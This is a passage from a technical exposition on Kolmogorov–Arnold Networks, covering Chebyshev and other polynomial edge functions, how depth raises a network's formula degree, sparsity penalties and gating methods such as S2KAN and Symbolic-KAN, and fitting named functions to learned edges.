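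The list of available bases keeps growing. Noorizadegan and colleagues describe a benchmark of eighteen families on handwritten digits, in which the little-known Gottlieb polynomials did best, and *SW-KAN* (2026) adds the Stieltjes–Wigert polynomials. For someone who wants a formula, the choice matters less than this variety suggests, because any family with one polynomial of each degree can express the same edges, and converting between families only requires adding and scaling coefficients. The basis still influences which edge training finds and how large the numbers in the conversion become.

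### The tanh trap

Many networks with "Chebyshev" in their name do not have polynomial edges. Chebyshev polynomials stay small only between −1 and 1, and outside that interval they grow very fast: $T_8(2)$ is 18,817. If one node's value strays to 2 during training, the next layer receives enormous numbers. Sidharth SS and colleagues prevent this by first passing the input through the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh$, an S-shaped function that squeezes every number into the interval from −1 to 1. Their edge function is

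$$\varphi(x) = \sum_k a_k\,T_k(\tanh x)$$

Khalid, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, write the Chebyshev edge with a second addition, a multiple of a standard function $\sigma$, usually the SiLU curve that the original KAN also contains:

$$\varphi(x) = w_b\,\sigma(x) + \sum_k w_k\,T_k(\tanh x)$$

Neither part is a polynomial in $x$, since the second levels off for large inputs much as SiLU does for large negative ones.

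The mistake is easy to make because the stored coefficients look the same with or without the tanh. For example, if the software applies the cubic edge $0.8 - 0.6x^2 + 1.6x^3$ to $\tanh x$ instead of $x$, the real edge gives 0.83 at $x = 0.5$ where the polynomial gives 0.85, a difference someone might miss in a quick check. At $x = 2$, the real edge gives 1.68 and the polynomial gives 11.2.

The placement of the tanh determines how much of the polynomial form survives. If the network applies tanh once, to the raw inputs, and all later edges are plain polynomials, then the output is a polynomial in $u_1 = \tanh x_1$, $u_2 = \tanh x_2$ and so on. Little is lost if the reader treats the $u$'s as the variables. If every layer has its own tanh, the second layer computes things like $\tanh(u_1 + u_2^2)$, which can't be rewritten as a finite sum of powers. The nested formula is still exact, but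 terms that would cancel in a polynomial can't be combined when they are inside separate tanh functions.

The designers have good reasons for accepting this. The slope of $T_8$ at $x = 1$ is 64, while the slope of $T_8(\tanh x)$ never exceeds 8. Noorizadegan and colleagues describe failures of deep stacks of raw polynomials and several remedies. One remedy applies a second tanh to the sum at each node, which takes the network even further from a polynomial.

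For the inputs there is a remedy that keeps the formula. If the data run from 10 to 30, the linear map $u = (x - 20)/10$ brings them into the interval from −1 to 1, and a polynomial in $u$ is a polynomial in $x$. Sidharth SS and colleagues included min–max scaling, a map of this kind, in their experiments with handwritten digits. It's usually wise to leave $u$ in the printed formula. In terms of $x$, the short expression $T_3(u) = 4u^3 - 3u$ becomes

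$$0.004x^3 - 0.24x^2 + 4.5x - 26$$

and its symmetry around $x = 20$ is no longer visible. Hidden nodes are harder to treat, since their values shift throughout training and no linear map chosen in advance can promise to contain them. Networks that stay polynomial therefore tend to need low degrees.

### Composing a whole network

Once every edge really is a polynomial, substitution gives the formula for the whole. Take a network of shape [2, 2, 1] whose first layer has only linear edges, so that its hidden nodes hold

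$$h_1 = x + y, \qquad h_2 = x - y$$

Let the two edges of the second layer be $t^2/4$ and $-t^2/4$. The output in nested form is then the identity that the trained network in *KAN 2.0* uses for products:

$$\frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}$$

Expanding the two squares gives $x^2 + 2xy + y^2$ and $x^2 - 2xy + y^2$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $4xy$, and dividing by 4 gives $xy$. With a Chebyshev basis, software would store the edge $t^2/4$ as $\tfrac18T_0 + \tfrac18T_2$ and the other edge as its negative, so the constants also cancel. Even in this example, inputs $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1 give hidden values $h_1$ and $h_2$ that range from −2 to 2, beyond the Chebyshev basis's usual interval of −1 to 1.

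Training never lands exactly on such values. Suppose that it produces

$$h_1 = 0.99x + 1.01y, \qquad h_2 = x - y, \qquad \text{output} = 0.26h_1^2 - 0.25h_2^2$$

The first square is $0.9801x^2 + 1.9998xy + 1.0201y^2$. Multiplying it by 0.26 and subtracting a quarter of the second square gives the expanded form. With coefficients rounded to six decimals, it is

$$1.019948\,xy + 0.004826\,x^2 + 0.015226\,y^2$$

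or about $1.020xy + 0.005x^2 + 0.015y^2$. Apart from the rounding, this is the network, and any reader will want to cross out the last two terms.

### When small terms can go

A small coefficient alone does not justify removing a term. If $x$ and $y$ stay between −1 and 1, the two small terms together never exceed $0.004826 + 0.015226$, or about 0.02, while the output reaches 1.04. Someone who drops them can report that bound as the maximum error on this range. But at $x = 0.1$ and $y = 10$, the network gives 2.54 and the shortened formula gives 1.02, because $y^2$ is 100 while $xy$ is only 1. The size of a coefficient also depends on the units. If $y$ is a length, switching from metres to millimetres divides the coefficient of $xy$ by a thousand and that of $y^2$ by a million, although the function is the same.

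A shortened formula with a small maximum error can also differ qualitatively from the network. The formula $1.020xy$ is zero whenever $x$ is zero, but the network gives 0.015 at $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. For most predictions this makes no difference, but it would be wrong to infer from the shortened formula that the network's output vanishes when either input does.

There is some reason to doubt that the terms belong to the phenomenon behind the data. Each coefficient is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a slight change in the trained weights can almost eliminate it. The coefficient of $x^2$, for example, is $0.2548 - 0.25 = 0.0048$. If training had stopped with 0.255 instead of 0.26 in the second layer, a change of 2%, this coefficient would have been −0.0001, while that of $xy$ would have moved only from 1.020 to 1.010.

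A more direct test is to remove both terms, refit the remaining coefficient, and compare errors on new data that was not used in training. The power of this test depends on the amount of data. If each measurement has random noise of about 0.05, then with 100 measurements the uncertainty in a fitted coefficient of $y^2$ is roughly 0.015, so the test could not distinguish a real term of that size from none. With 10,000 measurements, the uncertainty is ten times smaller, and a real term would be easy to detect.

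Prior knowledge can settle part of the question without any data. If exchanging $x$ and $y$ cannot matter, as with the sides of a rectangle, the coefficients of $x^2$ and $y^2$ must be equal. Here they are 0.005 and 0.015, so at least their difference is an error from training. If the network was meant to learn the area of a rectangle, both terms should be dropped, along with the extra 0.020 in front of $xy$. Dropping the 0.020 corrects the network, and it raises the largest gap between formula and network on the square from 0.02 to 0.04, reached at $x = y = 1$, where the network gives 1.04.

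### How the degree grows with depth

In the multiplying network the second layer squares linear expressions, so the result has degree 2. If the first layer had quadratic edges too, it could square quadratic expressions and reach degree 4. In general, suppose that the values entering a layer have degree at most $d$ in the network's inputs. An edge of degree $P$ raises such a value to at most the $P$-th power, which has degree $Pd$. Adding edges at a node cannot increase the degree. The inputs themselves have degree 1, so each of $L$ layers multiplies the limit by $P$:

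$$\text{effective degree} = P^L$$

With cubic edges, the formula's degree can reach 9 after two layers, 27 after three and 81 after four. If the layers have different degrees, the maximum is the product of those degrees. A chain of three edges that each compute the Chebyshev polynomial $T_3$ reaches the maximum, because composing Chebyshev polynomials gives another Chebyshev polynomial: $T_3(T_3(T_3(x))) = T_{27}(x)$. The nested form uses only cubics with small coefficients, but expanding it gives a leading coefficient of $2^{26}$, or 67,108,864. Depth can therefore cause the cancellation described above even if no edge has a degree above 3.

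The effective degree is an upper limit on the formula's degree. The highest terms may cancel, as the squares do in the network for $xy$, or their coefficients may be zero from the start. In a trained network with inexact coefficients, these terms are usually small but not zero. With several inputs, the number of possible terms rises with the degree.

### One parameter, several coefficients

Suppressing unwanted high powers is not simple in a network with more than one layer, because the powers do not each have their own parameter. Noorizadegan and colleagues show this with an example small enough to write out. The network has one input $x$, two hidden nodes and one output. All edges are quadratics in the Chebyshev basis, with no tanh, so the output is a polynomial of degree 4.

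Consider the path through one of the hidden nodes. The edge into the node has the coefficients $a_0, a_1, a_2$ and the edge out of it $b_0, b_1, b_2$. The node holds $h = (a_0 - a_2) + a_1x + 2a_2x^2$, and the edge out of it computes $b_0 + b_1h + b_2(2h^2 - 1)$. Collecting powers of $x$ gives

$$\begin{aligned}
C_4 &= 8a_2^2b_2 \\
C_3 &= 8a_1a_2b_2 \\
C_2 &= 2a_2b_1 + (2a_1^2 + 8a_0a_2 - 8a_2^2)\,b_2 \\
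C_1 &= a_1b_1 + 4a_1(a_0 - a_2)\,b_2 \\
C_0 &= b_0 - b_2 + (a_0 - a_2)\,b_1 + 2(a_0 - a_2)^2\,b_2
\end{aligned}$$

where $C_k$ is the coefficient of $x^k$. The second node adds terms of the same form with its own parameters. The single parameter $a_2$ appears in all five lines.

The table illustrates the consequence using invented values, with $a_0 = 0$, $a_1 = 1$, $a_2 = 0.1$, $b_0 = 0$, $b_1 = 1$, $b_2 = 0.5$ and no second node. It shows the resulting polynomial and how it changes if we remove the fourth power by setting either $a_2$ or $b_2$ to zero.

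| Coefficient of | As trained | With $a_2 = 0$ | With $b_2 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | −0.59 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| $x$ | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| $x^2$ | 1.16 | 1 | 0.2 |
| $x^3$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| $x^4$ | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The term to remove was the smallest of the five. Removing it through $a_2$ also removes a cubic term ten times as large and changes all the other terms, while removing it through $b_2$ also removes most of the quadratic term. Having the second node produce $-0.04x^4$ disturbs the other terms less, but requires that node's $b_2$ to be negative. Two parts of the network then have to stay in balance, much as the two squares do in the network for $xy$.

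A single layer avoids these complications because its power coefficients are fixed weighted sums of the Chebyshev coefficients, as in the conversion at the start, and a computer can find the best ones by solving a system of linear equations. With two layers, products such as $a_2^2b_2$ appear, and training requires a search. As a result, a coefficient in the expanded polynomial, such as 1.16, is not stored in any one place in the network. Someone can still shorten the formula after training by deleting a term from the expanded polynomial, but the result may no longer correspond to any network of the same shape.

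### What polynomial edges can approximate

Keeping the edges polynomial and their degree low makes a formula easier to obtain. Networks with such edges can still approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs to within any tolerance, provided their depth and width are unlimited. Ismailov (2026) proves this in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks* for networks with only two kinds of edge: affine functions, which have the form $at + b$, and one fixed polynomial $\sigma$ of degree at least 2, the same on every edge where it appears.

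The proof first builds a square out of $\sigma$. Subtracting a polynomial from a shifted copy of itself lowers its degree by one, and repeating this eventually leaves a quadratic. For $\sigma(t) = t^3$, one subtraction is enough:

$$\sigma(t+1) - \sigma(t) = 3t^2 + 3t + 1$$

Affine edges can then remove $3t + 1$ and divide by 3, which leaves exactly $t^2$. The network can use squares to multiply any two values it has already computed, through the same identity by which the trained KAN in the original paper multiplied two numbers. By multiplying and adding repeatedly, it can build every polynomial in its inputs. The last step uses the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which implies that polynomials can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded set as closely as desired.

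This argument depends on depth. Ismailov also considers networks with exactly two hidden layers, or three layers of edge functions, built from affine edges and one fixed continuous function $\sigma$. These networks can approximate everything if and only if $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, because a polynomial $\sigma$ limits the effective degree. If $\sigma$ is cubic, three layers reach degree 27 at most, however many nodes each layer has. A polynomial of degree 27 in one input crosses zero at most 27 times. A target that swings between 1 and −1 forty times crosses zero more often than that, so at some point where the target is 1 or −1, the polynomial is zero or has the wrong sign, and its error is at least 1. To approximate such a target more closely, the designer has to add layers or allow a higher degree.

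Tanh and SiLU, the functions behind the tanh trap, are not polynomials, so this restriction does not apply to them. With either as $\sigma$, two hidden layers are enough for universal approximation, but the network no longer reduces to a polynomial formula.

Ismailov's results also strengthen the case for the original spline KAN. He shows that deep spline KANs can approximate every continuous function without the smoothness assumption that Liu and colleagues needed, even if the degree and joining points of the splines are fixed.

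None of this says how large the network has to be, or whether training would find it. Nor is the construction meant for reading. With the cubic as the only nonlinear function, it computes a product as

$$xy = \frac{(x+y+1)^3 - (x+y)^3 - (x+1)^3 + x^3 - (y+1)^3 + y^3 + 1}{6}$$

For $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, the numerator is 36 and the result is 6. The expanded form is $xy$, but a reader given only the nested form would have to multiply out six cubes to see this.

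## Keeping the formula short during training

Ordinary training minimizes only the error, so it does not favour short formulas. If an edge function is a cubic and the data require only $x^2$, training still adjusts all four coefficients. The three unneeded ones usually end up close to zero but not exactly zero, because noise in the data shifts the best-fitting values slightly and nothing makes gradient descent stop at exactly zero.

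Statisticians often deal with this by adding an L1 penalty to the error, which is a constant times the absolute value of each coefficient. Suppose that the data alone would give a coefficient $c$ the value 0.03, and that training minimises

$$\tfrac12(c - 0.03)^2 + 0.05\,|c|$$

The minimum is at exactly zero. With 1 in place of 0.03 it is at 0.95, so the penalty also shrinks useful terms.

A solver designed for the L1 penalty can set coefficients to exactly zero, but gradient descent usually steps past zero. The penalty's slope does not shrink near zero, so with steps of 0.001, a coefficient at 0.0004 moves to −0.0006 and then back. Bagrow and Bongard point out that an L1 penalty combined with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, generally shrinks coefficients without making them exactly zero.

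Deleting small coefficients after training is risky in a network with several layers. Suppose a hidden node holds $0.01x^2$ and the next edge multiplies it by 100. The network computes $x^2$, but deleting every coefficient below 0.02 makes the output zero. With curved edges, the damage also depends on the input. If a node holds $h = x + 0.02y$ and the next edge computes $5h^3$, deleting $0.02y$ changes the output by 0.31 at $x = y = 1$ but by only 0.00004 at $x = 0$, $y = 1$. Shortening the formula during training is safer because the rest of the network can still adjust.

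### Penalties on whole edges

For the original KAN, Liu and colleagues penalised whole edge functions instead of single coefficients. They defined the size $|\varphi|$ of an edge function as the average of its absolute value over the training inputs, and the size $|\Phi|$ of a layer as the sum over its edges. Each layer also has an entropy, which is high when many edges share the total and low when a few edges account for most of it:

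$$S(\Phi) = -\sum_{\varphi \in \Phi} \frac{|\varphi|}{|\Phi|} \log \frac{|\varphi|}{|\Phi|}$$

Training then minimises

$$\text{error} + \lambda\Big(\mu_1 \sum_l |\Phi_l| + \mu_2 \sum_l S(\Phi_l)\Big)$$

where $\lambda$, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ set the strength of the penalties. The first penalty makes edge functions smaller, and the second concentrates what remains on few edges. Four edges of size 0.25 each have the same total as one edge of size 0.97 and three of size 0.01, so the L1 penalty can't distinguish them. Their entropies are 1.39 and 0.17. Liu and colleagues found that L1 alone was not enough.

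Pruning then keeps a node only if its largest incoming edge and largest outgoing edge both have a size above 0.01. Removing a node also removes all its edges, and training can continue on the smaller network.

This rule can make the same mistake as deleting small coefficients. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the edge that computes $0.01x^2$ has a size of only 0.0033, so pruning removes its node although the whole output depends on it. The penalty encourages such nodes, because halving the incoming edge and doubling the multiplier on the next one lowers the penalty without changing the output. *KAN 2.0* addresses the problem by computing importance scores backwards from the output, so that an edge's score depends on how much it contributes through later layers.

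The method also does not shorten the remaining edge functions. A cubic edge still has four coefficients, and a spline still has all its pieces.

### Choosing a degree for each activation

Researchers selected polynomial terms during fitting long before KANs. Alexey Ivakhnenko described networks of polynomials in *Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems* (1971). In the procedure that grew out of this work, each unit computes a quadratic in two of its inputs, with coefficients fitted by least squares. The program tries many pairs of inputs, keeps the units with the lowest error on a separate set of data, and uses their outputs as inputs to the next layer. It stops when the error on the separate data no longer falls. The separate data are essential because adding terms to a polynomial never worsens its fit to the data used to fit it.

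*Degree-Optimized Cumulative Polynomial Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Vanherreweghe, Pira and Rebentrost, 2025) cites Ivakhnenko's work and returns to the choice of degree. Unlike the KANs described so far, its network, CP-KAN, has its polynomials on the nodes. Each node forms a weighted sum of its inputs, as in an MLP, then applies a sum of Chebyshev polynomials up to the node's own degree $d$.

Before the main training, a program goes through the layers one at a time. For every node $i$ and every permitted degree $d$, it fits the coefficients by least squares and records the mean squared error, $\mathrm{MSE}_{i,d}$. A variable $q_{i,d}$ is 1 if node $i$ gets degree $d$ and 0 otherwise. The program then looks for the values that minimise

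$$\sum_{i,d} \mathrm{MSE}_{i,d}\, q_{i,d} + \alpha \sum_i \Big(\sum_d q_{i,d} - 1\Big)^2$$

The first sum is the total error of the chosen degrees. The second is zero only if every node has exactly one degree. The program searches by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and, as it runs, accepts fewer of the changes that worsen the result. Gradient descent then trains the weights and, optionally, the coefficients, with the degrees fixed.

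Vanherreweghe and colleagues present this as a way to avoid trying every combination of degrees, whose number grows exponentially with the number of nodes. But no term in the objective links two nodes, so one only needs to compare the degrees for each node separately, as their own integer-programming variant does.

The objective as printed does not favour short polynomials either. Suppose a node's errors for degrees 0 to 3 are 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.049. Degree 3 has the lowest error, although it barely improves on degree 2. The program compares polynomials on the same data it fitted them to, so the highest permitted degree always has the lowest error or ties for it. The experimental settings also list a "complexity weight", which may favour lower degrees. If each degree added 0.01 to the objective, the node in the example would get degree 2. Some experiments set this weight to zero.

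The main test used 200,000 rows of financial market data with 79 input features. The best CP-KAN reached a validation $R^2$ of 0.0376, compared with 0.0296 for the best MLP and 0.0293 for the best tree-based model. Such low scores are normal for this task. A transformer averaged 0.0345, higher than the 0.0241 for CP-KAN with annealing, although Vanherreweghe and colleagues write that CP-KAN consistently outperformed sequence models. CP-KAN used far fewer parameters, 1,571 against 17,185. An ordinary Chebyshev KAN with 7,609 parameters averaged −0.46, which is worse than always predicting zero.

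On house prices, CP-KAN matched an MLP after a logarithmic transformation, with an error of 0.0009, while two tree-based methods reached 0.0002. On handwritten digits, the annealing version classified 37% correctly, and the three other ways of choosing degrees classified about 11% correctly, which is close to chance. An exact solver for each node's error therefore did worse than an approximate one, which suggests that this error is a poor basis for choosing the degree. None of these tasks has a known formula to recover, so the tests show that a small polynomial network can sometimes predict well, but not that anyone could read it.

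### Gates on individual terms

S2KAN, the method that Bagrow and Bongard developed alongside symbolic fidelity, selects individual terms while the network trains. Each edge function is a sum of candidates from a dictionary:

$$\varphi(x) = \sum_m z_m c_m \psi_m(x) + z_s\,\varphi_{\text{spline}}(x)$$

The functions $\psi_m$ can be named functions such as $x^2$ or $\log x$, Chebyshev polynomials, and Fourier terms, which are sines and cosines of different frequencies. The last term is an ordinary KAN edge, with its spline and SiLU curve. Every candidate has a gate $z$, which is 1 if the candidate is in the formula and 0 otherwise. An edge disappears when all its gates are 0.

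For the Chebyshev terms, the software scales each edge's inputs linearly instead of applying tanh, so an edge with only Chebyshev terms and powers of $x$ is a polynomial. The experiments use broader dictionaries, and the resulting formulas usually contain sines, roots or logarithms.

Gradient descent can't adjust a switch that is either on or off. During training, the software therefore draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each gate, stretches the interval so that it runs from −0.1 to 1.1, and cuts off everything outside 0 and 1. A draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, while a draw of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1. The gate can thus be exactly open or closed, while a learnable parameter $a$ gradually changes the odds. With the paper's settings, the probability that a gate is not zero is

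$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + 1.6)}}$$

Most gates start near $a = 0$, where $p$ is 83%, but the spline gate starts at $a = -1$, where $p$ is 65%. After training, the software keeps the terms with $p$ above 50% and sets their gates to 1.

The training objective sets a price on each term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 \log(\mathrm{MSE} + 10^{-12}) + \beta\,\frac{k_w \log n}{2n}$$

The first part measures the error. Because of the logarithm, halving the mean squared error lowers this part by the same amount whether the error is large or small, and the tiny constant keeps the logarithm finite. In the second part, $k_w$ is the expected number of parameters in use. It is the sum of the gate probabilities, with a weight of 1 for an ordinary term and 15 for a spline, which has 13 coefficients and two scale factors. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $n$ is the number of fitting examples.

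For the concrete data, $n$ is 659 and $\log n / 2n$ is about 0.0049. At $\beta = 1$, a single term is worth keeping only if it lowers the mean squared error by about 1%, and a spline only if it lowers it by about 14%. This penalty comes from the Bayesian information criterion, a statistical rule for comparing models of different sizes. Bagrow and Bongard use the rule as motivation rather than applying it exactly, partly because the gates are random and some data violate the rule's assumption of independent errors.

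### Results on four real datasets

Bagrow and Bongard compared S2KAN with a spline KAN of the same shape on four prediction tasks: the noise of an aircraft wing section in a wind tunnel, the strength of concrete, the output of a power plant, and the temperature at which materials become superconducting. They split the data into training, validation and test sets in ten different ways and trained each network from three random starting points per split. Each network trained for 5,000 passes through the data, and they kept the version with the lowest validation error. S2KAN trained without a penalty for the first 500 passes and then with $\beta = 1$. The table shows medians over the 30 fits.

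| Dataset | Active functions, KAN → S2KAN | Parameters, KAN → S2KAN | Test $R^2$, KAN → S2KAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing noise | 30 → 26 | 450 → 104 | 0.911 → 0.912 |
| Concrete strength | 448 → 61 | 6,720 → 76 | 0.915 → 0.894 |
| Power plant output | 25 → 16 | 375 → 37 | 0.932 → 0.937 |
| Superconductor temperature | 30 → 16 | 450 → 61 | 0.696 → 0.682 |

For concrete, S2KAN removed 86% of the edge functions and almost 99% of the parameters. The typical prediction error rose 8%, from 4.90 to 5.27 megapascals (MPa). The superconductor model also lost some accuracy, while the other two models were slightly more accurate than the spline KAN.

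The baseline had neither a penalty nor pruning, so all 448 of its edge functions remained active. The comparison shows that most of a spline KAN can be unnecessary, but not that gates work better than the L1 and entropy penalties.

The formula for concrete is still long. A typical fit has 45 active edges in the first layer, 16 in the second, and about 75 terms in total, all of them named functions or Fourier terms. The median symbolic fidelity, with one primitive and $\epsilon = 0.01$, is 77.8%, compared with zero for the spline KAN. S2KAN has an advantage on this score because its dictionary contains the same lines, squares and sines that the score uses as primitives. For wing noise and superconductors, a typical fit also keeps two splines, so the formula isn't fully symbolic.

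### Physically sensible responses

A shorter formula might also give more plausible predictions between data points. Bagrow and Bongard tested this for concrete, which normally gains strength as it ages. For each of 181 recipes, they varied only the age, within the range recorded for that recipe. The spline KAN predicted a strength loss of more than 1 MPa at some point for 63.5% of the recipes, and S2KAN for 8.8%. S2KAN did better on this measure in all ten splits of the data, although its test error was higher.

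They also found a clear difference between S2KAN and the spline KAN in predicting wing noise. In 92 recorded conditions, the measured sound falls steadily at frequencies above its loudest point. S2KAN reproduced this fall without a significant reversal in 94.6% of these cases, compared with 70.1% for the spline KAN. Over the full dataset, however, the spline KAN was better at predicting whether the sound would get louder or quieter when the air speed changed. It was correct in 95.7% of cases, compared with 91.3% for S2KAN.

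For the power plant, both models nearly always predicted less output in warmer air. Higher air pressure should increase output, but S2KAN met the criterion for this in only 54.1% of the tests and the spline KAN in 35.8%. The superconductor models sometimes predicted temperatures below absolute zero, S2KAN for 2.65% of the materials and the spline KAN for 5.10%.

These differences may not come from the gates alone, because the two methods also used different error measures and only S2KAN had a penalty. For the concrete data, both methods received the logarithm of age as an input, which people chose because strength grows roughly logarithmically with age. S2KAN could discard the raw age and keep the logarithm.

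One fitted concrete formula is hard to read even though its response is sensible. Its most important branch combines a linear function of log-age with two Fourier terms and accounts for 14.2 MPa of the 24.7 MPa gain predicted between day 3 and day 365. The branch rises throughout this period at a gradually slowing rate, but a reader who sees the Fourier terms might conclude that concrete strength goes up and down periodically. Nothing prevents the branch from turning downward beyond the recorded ages.

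### When a short formula loses the chaos

A formula can have a small average error and still fail to preserve the behaviour that matters. Bagrow and Bongard trained networks on a simulated food chain of plants, herbivores and carnivores, whose populations change chaotically. The networks predicted how much each population would change in the next short time step. To simulate a longer period, a program uses each prediction to compute the next input.

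A system is chaotic if its largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which trajectories from two nearly identical starting points move apart, is positive. For this system, the exponent is about 0.0081. The table shows medians over ten random starting points.

| Model | Parameters | One-step error | Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spline KAN | 405 | 0.000050 | 0.0067 |
| S2KAN, $\beta = 0$ | 289 | 0.000051 | 0.0069 |
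| S2KAN, $\beta = 0.1$ | 178 | 0.000088 | 0.0066 |
| S2KAN, $\beta = 1$ | 88 | 0.000271 | 0.00001 |

At $\beta = 1$, the one-step error was still small in absolute terms, but the exponent fell almost to zero and the typical model was no longer chaotic. One of the ten models diverged, and another settled into a constant state. Yet these models had the highest symbolic fidelity of the four groups, with a median of 100% for three primitives even at the strict tolerance. The other groups also had failures that their medians don't show, since three of the ten spline KANs had an exponent of zero or below.

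Strong compression does not always have this effect. On the Ikeda map, a chaotic system from optics, S2KAN at $\beta = 1$ reduced the parameters from 720 to 288 and the one-step error from 0.0141 to 0.0032. The median exponent stayed at its correct value of 0.508, though one of the ten models still went wrong in the long run. For both systems, Bagrow and Bongard chose dictionary terms that resemble parts of the true equations, such as $1/(1+x^2)$ for the Ikeda map. Someone who doesn't know the equations might not include such terms.

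### Tests with known formulas

When the true formula is known, researchers can check whether the gates find the short version. Bagrow and Bongard tested ten standard targets on noise-free data, with three network shapes for each. The spline KAN's typical error was at most 1% of the target's standard deviation in 29 of the 30 combinations, and S2KAN's was in 23. S2KAN fell furthest behind on $\sin(x^2)\cos x - 1$, in a network with three adding nodes and one multiplying node, where its median $R^2$ was 0.80, compared with 1.0000 for the spline KAN.

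The result for $x^3 + x^2 + x$ matters most for polynomial edges. A network with a single edge could write this target with three terms from the dictionary, because

$$x^3 + x^2 + x = \tfrac14 T_3(x) + x^2 + \tfrac74 x$$

S2KAN fitted the target well but used a median of 20.1 parameters, more than the 15 of the spline KAN. All the terms other than the spline add up to only 17 parameters, so the spline almost certainly stayed in the formula. The logarithm in the objective is a likely reason. With 1,024 examples, including a spline improves the objective if it lowers the mean squared error by about 10%, and without noise in the data, another 10% reduction may always be possible, however small the error already is.

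With sines and $1/x$ in its dictionary, S2KAN recovered both factors of $(\sin x)/x$ in a network that multiplies two edge functions. When Bagrow and Bongard removed $1/x$, the spline learned the shape of $1/x$ almost exactly in three of five runs. The spline can thus replace a missing function, but a person still has to recognise that function from the curve, and a strong penalty may remove the spline before it has learned anything useful.

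### One named function per edge

Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic—KAN*, go further and allow no spline in the final network. Each node, which they call a unit, has several candidate edges. An edge forms a weighted sum of all the values from the previous layer and applies a mixture of functions from a library, such as $x$, $x^2$, sine and exponential. By the end of training, each unit uses a single edge with a single function $f$ and computes

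$$A\,f(\gamma s + \beta) + B$$

where $s$ is the weighted sum and the other letters are constants.

The mixture narrows gradually during training. Each function has a score, and a softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. A temperature setting controls how unequal the shares are. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9% at temperature 1, but 99.3%, 0.7% and almost nothing at temperature 0.2. Training starts at a high temperature, with some randomness to try different functions, and then lowers the temperature. An entropy penalty discourages nearly equal shares, and a second penalty discourages edges of the same unit from choosing the same function.

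The software then hardens the network by keeping only the top function on each edge and the edge with the clearest choice in each unit. It can also remove whole units. Hardening changes the output slightly, so a final round of training readjusts the remaining constants.

On $x^2$, with 250 examples between 0 and 5, the method worked as intended. A network with two layers of two units kept one unit in each, the first computing $x$ and the second $x^2$, and its relative error was about 0.00001. The second target was

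$$\frac{\sin 3x}{1+x^2} + 0.4\cos 5x$$

With 650 examples, the relative error was 0.8%. The chosen functions included sine, cosine and $1/(1+x^2)$, all of which appear in the target, but the network combined them differently. Its first layer used $x^2$ and sine, its second used two sines, and its last used cosine and $1/(1+x^2)$. Someone who saw only the list of chosen functions might think the network had found the true formula.

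Faroughi and colleagues also tested the method on a modified Van der Pol oscillator, a system with self-sustaining oscillations. They gave the method the form of the equations but left three constants unknown. From 100 measurements over 20 time units, it recovered the constants 1, 0.01 and 1 as 1.0000, 0.0099 and 0.9998. The network's formula described the motion over time, not the equations, and its arrangement of functions changed when the time span was 50 units instead of 20.

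For two further problems, the table shows the relative errors of Symbolic-KAN, an MLP, and a KAN whose edges use Chebyshev polynomials up to degree 3. Training penalised all three for violating a given differential equation.

| Problem and exact solution | Symbolic-KAN | Chebyshev KAN | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction–diffusion, $\sin^3 6x$, from −2 to 2 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 | 0.15 |
| Reaction–diffusion, $\sin^3 6x$, from −4 to 4 | 0.009 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
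| Laplace equation, $\sin \pi x \,\sinh \pi y$ | 0.0011 | 0.0088 | 0.0027 |

In the hardest case, Symbolic-KAN's error was less than a twentieth of the baselines'. But its library included sine for both equations and the hyperbolic sine, $\sinh$, for the second. The baselines had to approximate these functions, so the advantage may come from the library as much as from the selection. The tests also do not isolate the effect of hardening on accuracy, because they compare the final network only with other architectures.

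The method also did not find the short solutions. In all the experiments with differential equations, Faroughi and colleagues switched off the removal of units, so each network kept its four layers of six units. Each unit contains one simple function, so the nested formula for the Laplace equation has about two dozen of them. The exact solution needs only one sine, one hyperbolic sine and a multiplication.

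## Replacing learned curves with named functions

The shortest formula for a trained network often needs functions that no polynomial equals. Take the rule in relativity for adding two velocities $u$ and $v$, measured as fractions of the speed of light:

$$\frac{u+v}{1+uv} = \tanh(\operatorname{artanh} u + \operatorname{artanh} v)$$

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. For $u = v = 0.5$, both sides give 0.8. The right side is a KAN with one hidden node and three edges. With cubic edges, the same network can only approximate the rule, and its expanded form has up to 46 terms. Someone who recognises the three curves, however, learns that velocities add once artanh has converted them to what physicists call rapidities.

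Liu and colleagues trained KANs on this rule. The network they designed by hand had five layers because they used separate layers for multiplication and division, but pruning produced a network with only two layers. They suggest that someone unfamiliar with rapidity could discover it from such a network. However, their pruned network had two hidden nodes, and rapidity needs only one, so its curves may have differed from those above.

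Named functions also obey identities that shorten a formula. When Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to divide positive numbers, it learned two logarithms and an exponential, which together compute $e^{\log x - \log y}$, and algebra software reduces this to $x/y$. If polynomials approximated the three curves instead, many extra terms would remain after simplification.

### Fitting one edge at a time

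The standard procedure for symbolic fitting comes from the original KAN paper. A program runs data through the trained network and records, for each edge, the values $x$ that enter and the values $y$ that leave. For every function $f$ in a library, it looks for four constants that make

$$y \approx a\,f(bx + c) + d$$

The program tries a grid of values for $b$ and $c$, then searches more finely around the best pair. Once $b$ and $c$ have values, $f(bx+c)$ is a known number for every sample, so linear regression gives the best $a$ and $d$ without a grid.

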